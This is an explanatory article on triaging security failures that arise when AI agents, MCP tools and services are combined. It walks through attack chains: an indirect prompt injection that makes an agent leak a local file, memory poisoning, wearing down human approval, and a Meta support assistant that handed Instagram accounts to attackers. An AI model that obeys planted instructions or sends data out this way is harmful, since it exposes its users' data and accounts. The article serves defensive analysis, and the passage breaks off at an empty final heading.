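# Triaging security failures that arise when AI agents, tools and services are combined

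## What agents are built from and how a security report is triaged

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. It might search a mailbox, open a file, run a program and send a message, reading each result before choosing the next step. Usually one company trains the model, another writes the application around it, and the tools can come from anywhere. Some security failures arise only when these parts are combined. Data may leak, or an attacker may take over an account, even though every component worked as designed and the agent had permission for every step. This is a composition failure, and its chain is the ordered steps from the attacker's input to the harm.

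Companies learn of many security flaws from outside researchers, who often report them for a reward. Triage means deciding whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is and who must act on it. This works well for a flaw in a single component but poorly for composition failures, which arise when components are combined. Part of the reason is how agents are built.

### The parts and their owners

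The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email itself. The host, the program that runs the agent, gives the model the user's request and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request for it. The host then makes the call, adds the result to the text and passes all of it back to the model. This growing text, called the context, is all the model receives about the task. It contains the user's instructions, the tool results and the contents of any web page side by side.

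Many hosts connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as access to a database or a code repository, and the host opens a separate connection to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not see into other servers, while the host keeps the full conversation, combines what the servers return and enforces security policy. The protocol is now stateless, meaning that each request is handled independently of earlier ones, but the agent system as a whole is not, because the host keeps the conversation history. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the host saves in one session and feeds back to the model in a later one.

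A host can pause before a tool call and ask the user for consent. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to get explicit consent before calling any tool, but its maintainers acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce this. The safeguard therefore depends on how well the host's developer implements it.

An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, possibly one that a different company runs. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries published joint guidance on agents. It concentrates on systems of several agents, and as the law firm Reed Smith summarises it, each of those agents has its own model, tools, permissions, data sources and memory. Every added agent brings another full set of parts, and ownership typically divides like this:

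| Part | Typical owner | What that owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI developer | Training, including how readily the model obeys instructions planted in content |
| Host | The company that sells or deploys the agent | Which tools connect, what enters the context, when the agent must stop |
| MCP server or other tool | A software vendor, an open-source maintainer or the customer's own staff | Input checks and permissions for that tool alone |
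| Memory | The host's maker or a database supplier | What the agent can save and how long it lasts |
| Other agents | Another team or company | Their own tools and their rules for accepting tasks |
| Consent prompt | The host's maker designs it, the user answers it | When it appears and how much it shows |

The industry divides responsibility in a similar way. *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, assigns defence against planted instructions largely to the companies that train models. It assigns conventional controls to deployers: isolating the agent's environment, granting it as little access as possible, watching for odd behaviour and keeping logs. Tool makers, host makers and users also have duties. Anthropic, which calls the host a harness, adds that a well-trained model can still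 be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

Planted instructions are a problem because everything reaches the model through the same context. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Snyk Labs, a security research group. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent has two MCP servers, one that fetches web content and one that converts files into Markdown, a plain-text format. It fetches the page and follows the hidden text as if the user had written it, which is called indirect prompt injection. It then reads a private file with the conversion server and sends the contents to the attacker through the fetching server. Both servers work as designed, but no control checks the later tool calls against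 the user's request for a summary.

### An ordinary report, from intake to public record

Triage is easiest to follow with a plain web bug. Suppose a researcher is testing an invoicing application that companies install on their own servers. The researcher signs in as one customer, changes the invoice number in the page's address, and sees another customer's invoice.

In the first stage, intake, the researcher writes up the steps and sends them to the vendor, either directly or through a platform such as HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports) for many companies. Google receives around 200 reports a week and wants each one to include clear reproduction steps and the security impact, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

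An engineer then judges whether the report is valid, meaning that it describes a security flaw and not the product working as intended. The invoice report is clearly valid, because customers may see only their own invoices and the application broke that rule. Many reports end at this stage. Google has said that roughly 90% of submissions have little or no practical significance for product security. Its engineers also close reports when the impact is small enough to accept the risk, or when colleagues had already found the problem.

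To reproduce the flaw, the engineer sets up two test accounts and repeats the request. The request succeeds every time because the outcome depends on one missing check.

The next step is to rate severity. *Agents vs. agents*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes an AI triage system its engineers built. Before scoring a report, the system must determine who the realistic attacker is, whether that person already has equivalent access by legitimate means, and whether the attack needs an unusual configuration. Here the attacker is any customer, who has no equivalent legitimate access, and the attack needs no unusual configuration. The score usually comes from CVSS, the common 0 to 10 scale. An attacker with an ordinary account can reach the application over a network, needs no special conditions or help from the victim, and can read confidential records but not alter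 or delete them. CVSS version 3.1 scores this at 6.5, which is medium.

The owner is also easy to find because one team maintains the invoice page. If the fault had been in another supplier's package, the report would have gone to that supplier. In the rules for its open-source bounty, Google told researchers to contact the owner of the vulnerable package first, and then show that the flaw could be triggered in Google's own project.

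The fix is a single check that the invoice belongs to the account requesting it. The engineer repeats the researcher's steps, and this time the application refuses the request. At Google, a report is marked "Fixed" only after a security engineer has verified the repair. The application's vendor then publishes an advisory with a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability, so that every company running the application knows which version to install. Reports about Google's Chrome browser become public automatically 14 weeks after they are closed as fixed.

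All this goes smoothly because one component broke one rule. The two-account test takes minutes, and the engineer can use it to confirm that the report is valid, support the severity score and later check the patch. The team responsible for the rule can also edit the code.

### What programmes ask for

Zheng and colleagues write that security programmes expect a reproducible proof of concept, demonstrable impact and an actionable path to remediation. Apple's guidelines are a strict version of the first two. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* reports that they require a working exploit or reliable proof of concept, numbered steps and an explanation of the impact. According to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, OpenAI reasons that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug and shows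 when an attacker can exploit it and what happens as a result. Engineers need all of that to write a fix.

OpenAI also has the most explicit rules for agents. When it opened its first bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). OpenAI (2026) partly reversed this position on 25 March 2026 with a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts abuse and safety risks even when they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The new program's conditions apply to different reports and are easy to confuse.

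- **Third-party prompt injection.** Attacker text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.
- **Other harmful actions by an OpenAI agent.** A report must indicate "plausible and material harm". OpenAI attaches no reproduction rate to this category. A separate entry covers agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.
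- **Flaws outside the listed categories.** OpenAI considers these case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

The 50% rule sets a bar for reports, but it also allows for failures that happen only some of the time. The invoice bug would reproduce every time, so nobody would think to set a threshold for it. The third category still reflects the old objection about discrete bugs, and so do the rewards. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward at launch as $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues with a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations.

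Jailbreaks, in which users prompt a model to bypass its restrictions, are out of scope. Flaws in connectors and MCP integrations are in scope if an attacker can use them to cause material harm. Researchers testing MCP risks must comply with the terms of service of any third party involved. This condition matters more for a chain than for a single bug, because a chain may involve several companies' services.

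OpenAI's two teams triage submissions together and may reroute a report between the safety and security programmes "depending on scope and ownership". Reports of access to data or functions beyond a user's authorised permissions belong in the Security Bug Bounty. The web-page example is hard to classify because the agent read a file that its user could already read. It is unclear whether anybody exceeded a permission, but an attacker ended up with the file. The report would fall on the safety side under the listed category of third-party prompt injection. The classification can affect the researcher's reward. In November 2026 OpenAI raised rewards in the security programme, where an exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, Pogorelec reports.

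### The workload behind the demands

Triage teams insist on proof partly because they are short of time. Elastic historically received 600 to 850 reports a year through HackerOne, and a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical one, or about 300 to 850 hours a year in total. In the first half of 2026 it received more than 1,390 reports, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At the same pace, those would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours in six months, about the full working time of one senior engineer. Elastic attributes the increase to language models, which let people write plausible reports with almost no effort. Most of its analysts' time goes to reports they close as informative or not applicable.

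Other programmes have cut back. HackerOne paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, and the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, had already left in January (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). In the autumn Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to the company (quoted in Martin, *Google stopped paying for tails*, 2026). Apple can freeze a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI submissions.

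Elastic responded with its AI triage system, which costs about $2 a report. On 764 past reports with known outcomes, it agreed with human engineers 85% of the time, and a human still makes the final decision on each report. The order of work matters for composition failures because the system assesses the written report before anyone tries to reproduce the problem, and about 70% of reports fail at that first stage. Much of that assessment involves recognising features that work as designed. For example, several Elastic products make requests to other servers on purpose, so a report about such a request counts only if the request bypasses a security control or lets an ordinary user trigger something reserved for administrators. This filter is sensible for single flaws, but a report of a chain made up entirely of permitted steps would be unlikely to pass unless the researcher explained the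 sequence very well.

Reproduction confirms about half of the findings that reach that stage. Elastic has not yet automated multi-step scenarios that need a browser, and it wants to improve how it handles submissions that refer to several vulnerabilities.

### Where a chain stops fitting

The web-page summary is harder to validate than the invoice bug because fetching a page, reading a file and requesting a web address are all normal tool calls. Zheng and colleagues describe agent-composition failures as multi-step, cross-component and stateful, "so each step may look intended in isolation". Vendors sometimes rule that such behaviour is intended.

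To reproduce the failure, the engineer has to rebuild the page, the two servers, the consent settings and the host's configuration, not just set up two test accounts. The model then has to follow the hidden text on that run. If the chain passes through memory, the engineer also needs the notes the host saved in an earlier session. Harm is also hard to demonstrate, because reading the file does no damage until a later call sends it out. A severity score for either server alone would not account for that loss.

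Remediation is difficult when no component's owner is responsible for the missing rule. In the example, the fetching server controls network access, the other server controls file conversion, the host selects the tools, and the user interface may handle consent. None of them enforces the rule that text from the web must not trigger a file read followed by an outbound transmission. Fixing ordinary bugs in either server leaves the path open. Researchers are usually told to contact the owner of the vulnerable package first, but that does not help here because neither package is vulnerable by itself.

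## How permitted steps add up to a breach

Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) documents a working demonstration of the web-page leak step by step. Snyk's researchers built an agent in LibreChat, an open-source chat application, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. They connected it to two MCP servers: Anthropic's official server for fetching web pages, and markdownify-mcp, a community project that converts web pages and local files to Markdown.

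### The chain, one owner at a time

The fetching server returned the page the user had asked for, so its maintainer would see a tool doing its job.

LibreChat then added the page to the model's context, including a paragraph that browsers do not display. Its developers would also call this correct, because a host that withheld tool results from the model would be useless.

Next the model sent a request for a local file through the conversion server, although the user had never mentioned one. That server is meant to convert files, and the request was well formed. The model's developer has the weakest defence of anyone involved, since resisting planted instructions is largely its job. Even so, the same request would have been fine if it had come from the user.

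Finally, the model called the fetching server again, with an outside address that included the file's contents. The server requested that address as it had the first one. The user never saw a confirmation prompt.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to four controls that failed together: content, authority, consent and audit. The content control failed when text from an untrusted page entered the context and steered later actions. The MCP specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, but Zheng and colleagues found that the reference software kit does no sanitising, and all five of their test injections passed through unchanged. The requirement would be hard for a server that fetches pages to meet, because a sentence that is harmless in a software manual can be an attack elsewhere.

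Authority failed because one workflow could use both file access and network access, though fetching a page needs only network access. Consent failed because the user had agreed only to a page fetch, and nobody asked again before the file read or the outbound request. More prompts might not have helped. In another Snyk demonstration, the code editor Cursor prompted the developer to approve a command that began as the developer expected but had the attacker's addition at the end. Snyk's researchers think most people would have approved it. Audit failed because every logged call was valid, and the attack was visible only to someone who read the calls together.

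Permitted steps only partly explain this case, because markdownify-mcp also had its own bugs. It did not check file paths, so it would read any file its process could open, and it fetched any address without filtering. Snyk reported both flaws to the maintainer on 6 May 2025 and supplied fixes the next day, which the maintainer merged. A triage engineer would therefore have had two ordinary vulnerabilities to accept, each with its own CVE.

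Those fixes limit the damage but don't remove the chain. A converter restricted to one documents folder must still read the documents there, and the same calls could send them out.

### Step checks and end-to-end rules

Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the agent's actions. A step check L takes one action and returns allow or deny. An end-to-end rule G takes the whole sequence and also returns allow or deny. In a composition failure, L(aᵢ) = allow for every i, but G(a₁, …, aₙ) = deny.

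A simple G needs only two labels. "Untrusted content read" turns on when a tool returns text that an outsider could have written, and "private data read" turns on when a tool returns private data. Both labels are off when the run starts, and once on, they stay on until it ends. G forbids sending data out while both are on. It allows a send when only the untrusted label is on because the agent has nothing private to send, and when only the private label is on because no outsider has had a chance to steer the agent, so the send presumably reflects the user's wishes.

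| Action | What the step check tests | Result | Label the action turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the page the user named | Whether the agent may fetch web addresses | Allow | Untrusted content read |
| Convert a local file | Whether the agent may read local files | Allow | Private data read |
| Fetch a second address, with text attached | Whether the agent may fetch web addresses | Allow | None |

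No single row contains a violation, and two rows together are not enough to establish a breach. In the first two, no data is sent out after the file is read, and the last two could be a user publishing a file on purpose.

Making L stricter does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent posts a file to a public code-sharing site. In one run, the user asked for this and the agent had read nothing from outside. In another, a web page planted the instruction. The post is identical in both runs, so a check that receives only the post must either let the breach through or block the user's legitimate request. A content filter might still recognise an obvious password file, but it would have more trouble with a summary of a confidential memo.

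The two-label rule is only one possible G, and it is the wrong one for some leaks. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares an executive summary by reading a salary spreadsheet, fetching industry benchmarks from the web, summarising both and emailing the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call and there is no attacker, yet the email sends out salary data meant for internal use. The paper calls this permission laundering. The two-label rule would stop the email, but only because the benchmarks came from the web. If they had come from an internal file, the untrusted label would have stayed off and the email would have gone through.

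Their own rule follows the data instead. Every value carries a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is a limit declared in advance for that tool. Suppose the salary data may go only to the user's screen, while the benchmarks may go to the screen or into an email. The intersection leaves only the screen, so the host blocks the email and still displays the summary. Budgets can shrink but never grow. Unless someone grants an explicit exception, no sequence of calls can give data a destination that one of its sources lacked.

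Jiang and colleagues tested this on 82 tasks, 56 of them adversarial, with five models that are now well behind the best. The rule reduced the attacks' success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. This protection depends on somebody describing every tool and data source correctly. In a separate test, the system blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks when the descriptions were naive.

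### The confused deputy

In the 1970s a user of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, wiped out its billing information with a compiler. Hardy explains how in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. It also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing file. The user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory.

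Hardy asks who was to blame and finds no good candidate. The code that produced the debugging file was correct when programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody granted the compiler permission for the directory, and nobody could have noticed the problem without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. It should have used the user's authority for the debugging file and its own authority only for the statistics. In the Snyk chain, the attacker chose the file and the user's setup supplied the permission to read it.

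Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but then found that some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which combine the reference to a file with the permission to use it. With capabilities, a user who could not write to the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. This repair is harder to apply to agents because a model must infer whose request a tool call carries out from a long text that mixes several sources, while the compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user.

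### Secure parts, insecure whole

Hardy's compiler was a single program with too much authority. Daryl McCullough instead studied whether systems that are each provably secure remain secure when connected. His *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) showed that they may not. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, works through a small example.

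Two machines, A and B, handle secret and public messages. A machine counts as secure if an observer of its public messages can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. Machine A sends and receives some number of secret messages, sends a public "stop" signal, and then reports publicly whether the number of secret messages was odd or even. The report reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because A can send a secret message at any time, so any secret input might have been followed by a secret output that reversed its effect on the report. Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

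When the two machines are connected, each one's secret outputs go to the other, and A's stop signal goes to B. Both machines count every message that passes between them. After three such messages and no input from outside, both report "odd". If somebody outside also sends one secret message to A, A has counted four and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". A public observer who sees the two reports differ can infer that a secret input arrived. Neither machine has changed, and each still meets the definition of security on its own.

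The definition ensured that a secret input alone would not affect public behaviour, but it was too weak to cover a secret input followed immediately by a public one, such as "stop". McCullough added a requirement for that case and called the stronger property restrictiveness. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes how connecting restrictive systems produces a system that is also restrictive.

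Whether a combined system stays secure also depends on how its parts are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that this family of security properties generally holds when systems are connected in a line, each feeding the next, but not when outputs return to an earlier system as feedback. Separability, a strict property, holds in both arrangements. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what public users observe, holds when there is no feedback. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback safely. An agent has feedback by design, since every tool result returns to the model and influences the next call.

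These theorems are about idealised machines, and the Snyk leak was much cruder than the odd-and-even example, since the file simply went out in a web request. But the theorems do show that proving each part secure does not prove the whole secure, unless the security property is one that survives connecting the parts. Zheng and colleagues tested eight combinations of agent protocols with model checking, an automated search for sequences of events that break a rule, and 30 of 43 cross-boundary security requirements failed. These are failures that the protocols' rules permit, so the count does not estimate how often real deployments leak.

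### What a monitor can decide from one run

A host could enforce an end-to-end rule with a monitor, a program that watches each action and stops the run before a violation. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor can use only the steps taken so far, not future steps or other runs that might have happened, so it can enforce a rule only if each run passes or fails by itself and a failing run can be recognised from a finite beginning. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

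Schneider's example forbids sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and rejects any send in the second state. The two-label rule works the same way with four states, one for each combination of labels, so a monitor can enforce it across several steps by storing two facts.

Other rules depend on what would have happened in a different run. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a trace as the record of one execution and a hyperproperty as a requirement on a whole set of traces. One example is noninterference, which requires that secrets not affect public output. Checking it involves comparing the run with another in which the secret was absent or different.

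Clarkson and Schneider illustrate this with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret. Removing the first two options leaves a system that always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the new system could also have come from the old one, but the new one leaks the secret completely. Someone who sees a single run with the output 1 cannot tell which system produced it.

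An agent can leak in the same way. Suppose it reads a job candidate's confidential salary history and then drafts an offer containing a single figure, which appears nowhere in that history. The history influenced the figure if the agent would have offered a different one without the file, but the log of one run does not show what it would have offered. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), which applies the theory to agents, proves this limit from the fact that a single run compared only with itself always matches.

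A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs. One method is taint tracking, which marks sensitive data and follows the mark through each operation. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny*, this catches every explicit movement of data from a marked source to an output, but raises some false alarms. It misses data that only influences a decision, as in the salary offer. Extending the tracking to decisions would reject nearly every disclosure made after the agent has read context it was not authorised to use, including disclosures that break no rule.

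The monitor in *ChainCaps* cannot determine which words in the context caused the model's next output, so it applies the tightest restriction from anything in the context. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate tasks. Clearing the restrictions between tasks reduced this to 20%.

Another approach, described in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025), is to have the monitor construct traces of the missing runs and compare them with the trace it observed. The person who writes the rule must provide a function that generates these traces. For the job offer, that might mean rerunning the task with a different salary history. But a model's answers can vary even when its input does not, so a different offer from a single rerun would prove little.

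Even a rule that fits within one run may be impossible to enforce if the monitor is in the wrong place. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can block from actions it can only observe. A host that approves each fetch can stop the third call in the table, while a logging service that receives a copy afterwards can only detect the violation once the file has gone.

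### Whether composition is to blame

There is good evidence that one agent holding all the same tools could fail in the same way, and a vendor might object that it is therefore misleading to blame composition. The Snyk demonstration used only one agent, and similar leaks need only one server. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes an attack on Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider submits a support ticket with hidden instructions, an employee runs an AI action on it, and internal data ends up in the outsider's ticket. A catalogue of MCP vulnerabilities by sammorrowdrums records a leak from private repositories through GitHub's server, which started with a malicious issue on a public repository. In both cases, one vendor's server provided the dangerous combination of access.

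So these leaks come from a combination of capabilities, not from the number of servers, vendors or agents. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2026) wants to find a productive way to run agents without giving them data or tools that could cause harm if misused.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal model of this. Suppose reaching a forbidden outcome f requires two capabilities, u₁ and u₂. An agent with only one of them cannot reach f, but two agents that pool them can. A diagram of arrows from one capability to the next cannot show this without an extra node for "u₁ and u₂", so a reviewer who checks capabilities one at a time will miss it. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The result also supports part of the vendor's objection, because only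 the combined set of capabilities matters in the model, so one agent holding both is as unsafe as two that share them.

Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks of tool use and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such combinations are common in ordinary work. Most of them lead to something useful, such as booking a flight once the price and visa checks are done, so the 42.6% figure is not the share of tasks that are unsafe.

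*How ReBAC can Limit the Blast Radius of Agent Composition Flaws*, by joe-b-security, gives an example in which two customer service agents split the work. A support agent answers tickets but cannot open the customer database. An operations agent can query the database and writes its findings to a shared store. An attacker submits a ticket containing hidden instructions and requests a $2,400 refund on another customer's account. Refunds above $1,000 need a financial review, so the support agent delegates the task to the operations agent, which looks up the customer and writes a note that includes personal details, as an investigator normally would. The support agent reads the note and replies to the attacker with the customer's name, address, phone number, email and account balance.

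The support agent could not have leaked this data alone, because it had no access to the database. A role-based check of each step still passes, because support agents may read from the results store and the check does not cover where the note's contents came from. joe-b-security adds that a smaller leak could happen without an attack if the support agent included the customer's email address in a reply to confirm where the refund would go. The demonstration uses scripted agents, so it shows that the path exists but not how often a real model would take it.

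The vendor could still correctly reply that a single agent with both sets of tools would have leaked the record too, probably more easily, so the split did not create the dangerous combination. But the operator had split the tools to keep the agent that talks to strangers away from the database, and the shared store undid that safeguard. A reviewer who compared each agent with its own permissions would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

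## What is carried over and what is lost between steps

The refund leak depended on a note that one agent wrote and another read later. If the note had contained only a ticket number, the support agent's reply would have been harmless. Whether an agent's action is safe often depends on earlier events that are not visible in the action itself. For example, sending a password reset link to the email address on an account is routine, but it gives an attacker the account if the attacker replaced that address five minutes earlier.

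State is the information that one step leaves for a later one. Agent systems carry it mainly in the conversation context, long-term memory, live credentials and delegated permissions.

### Text that stays in the session

Anything an agent reads early in a session stays in its context and can affect any later action. Suppose a company's agent is comparing suppliers and reads a brochure that lists a new bank account for one of them. Hours later, an employee asks the agent to pay that supplier's invoice, and the agent uses the account number from the brochure. The payment log records the employee's request, the right supplier and the right amount, but not that the account number came from a document an outsider could have written.

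Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) calls this session context contamination. An attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning, but no single step triggers a safety control. The data need not include an instruction. The brochure contains only a false statement, so a filter that looks for commands aimed at the model would find nothing.

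The 2025 list was largely a forecast based on interviews and threat modelling. For the revision, Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, drew on twelve months of exercises against deployed agents. It found context contamination and gradual escalation "highly effective and difficult to detect". Detecting them required analysing behaviour across the full session, which most of the systems could not do.

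The testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. They wore people down with repeated requests, influenced whether the system asked for approval at all, or escalated in steps so small that none clearly needed review. Once someone had started the agent, several attacks ran to completion without human involvement and ended in stolen data or access to further systems. Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts, so readers can tell which attacks worked best but not what share of agents is vulnerable.

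The attacker carries information forward too. In many of the most damaging chains, the testers first learned the names of the agent's tools or other internal details, often just by asking. A triage engineer might dismiss that disclosure as trivial, and it would not appear in the log of the later attack.

In long sessions, many hosts replace older text with a summary to save space. The summary might keep the supplier's new account number but drop the brochure it came from. Even an engineer who read everything the model received just before the payment could not then trace the number to its source.

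### Notes that outlast the session

Long-term memory can stretch the gap between cause and harm from hours to weeks. The host often loads a saved note without the email or web page that prompted it. A poisoned note then looks like something the agent learned from its user.

Microsoft's red team frequently planted such notes in deployed systems, often through indirect prompt injection. One successful injection was enough because the agent carried the note into later sessions. Outside researchers have also studied this weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

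A triage engineer can easily misdiagnose a failure caused by an agent's memory. Suppose a malicious web page caused the agent to save a note in the victim's memory store. If the engineer repeats only the final session on a new test account, the agent behaves normally because that account doesn't have the note. Taking down the page doesn't protect the victim, because the note is still in the memory store.

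### Credentials and permissions

When a user signs in to a service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that stands in for the password until the token expires or someone revokes it. The browser or host stores the token and sends it with each later request. The service's log then records a valid request from the right user, but not whether the user wanted the request or whether the task they signed in for had already ended.

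A delegated permission may be a setting the user changed, earlier consent, or authority one agent passes to another with a task. The host reads the setting to decide whether to ask before acting. An agent that receives a task may treat the task itself as proof that somebody approved it.

One of the July attacks involved both a user's open accounts and a permission the user had given earlier. Constantin reports that Manifold Security, a security firm, found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant did not check whether a click came from the user, so another browser extension could forge one and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high by default, and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, because the assistant then read the data silently. The forged click is identical in both cases,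 so an engineer who examined only the click would miss the setting that raised the severity.

Agents can also pass permissions to one another, as in ServiceNow's business software, where agents cooperate on tasks. Microsoft's revised list includes "inter-agent trust escalation", in which a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it does not have and a coordinating agent accepts the claim without checking it. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, except that the confusion comes from ordinary language instead of a system call. The last log entry would show an authorised agent taking a permitted action, while the false claim is in an earlier message. Formal models of agent protocols have produced similar sequences, in which a credential remains valid after it is needed or a permission widens as agents pass it on.

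### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords on Facebook, with Instagram to follow, and Meta was starting to offer it to people who could not log in. The same announcement described a different AI system that had stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits, which "in isolation, look harmless" to a human reviewer.

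Over the last weekend of May, attackers posted pro-Iranian images and messages from the Obama White House's old Instagram account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, according to Krebs on Security (2026). 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the beauty retailer Sephora as a victim. The hackers said they had asked the support assistant to attach a new email address to somebody else's account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address, and anyone who gave the code back could reset the password. The code proved that the person controlled the new address, but not that they owned the account. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta's system also used physical location as a sign that a request was legitimate, and the attackers could fake that.

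In *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, Meta attributed the takeovers to "a bug in a separate code path" and maintained that the support tool itself "functioned as intended". The system did not properly check the address supplied by the requester against the one on the account, and it sent a reset link to the unknown address.

Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were affected (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 residents an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners, and the 20,225 total is probably an upper bound for the same reason. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that internal Meta documents listed roughly 34,000 affected accounts, of which 20,000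 were breached and more than 3,500 had their user names taken over and changed. The other 14,000 may include accounts where the attacker reset the password but could not pass two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

According to the Maine filing, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, so attackers had about six weeks. It is less clear when they found the flaw. Isaac and Tan's article says they found it in May, which is too late to fit the filing, but a photo caption in the same article says March. Neither the article nor Meta's letter mentions anyone reporting the flaw to Meta before 31 May. There is good evidence that attackers knew of the flaw for weeks, but no evidence that Meta's triage team received a warning and rejected it.

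Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled the outstanding reset links and blocked access to affected accounts until their users authenticated again. Meta may not have closed every route immediately. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that a Meta spokesperson said the issue was fixed on Monday 1 June, but more users reported losing their accounts on Tuesday. Members of the Telegram channels where the method had spread claimed it still worked. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*, also reports that the hacks ended that week.

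On 5 June Meta had still not fixed the faulty check, but it promised to do so before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and leave all other products running.

By Meta's account, this was closer to the invoice bug than to the web-page leak, because one check failed and the same company owned the assistant and the code behind it. Strictly, then, it was not a composition failure, because one component did not work as designed. It still shows the weakness of reviewing components separately, since someone who tested only the assistant would have seen it accept an address and pass it on, as intended.

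The fix also depends on the order of events. In Meta's version, the reset link went to an address that was not on the account, so checking the address against the account record would have stopped it. In the video that Krebs on Security describes, the attacker first told the assistant to link the new address to the account. If that change had already taken effect, the same check would pass because the attacker's address would already be on file. A safe check has to use the address on file before the conversation began. The final reset request doesn't contain that address, and the account record may no longer contain it either.

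Two-factor authentication protected accounts because the owner had set it up before the attack and the attacker could not replace it by asking. The hackers said their method failed on accounts that had it.

### How several agents could lose the evidence

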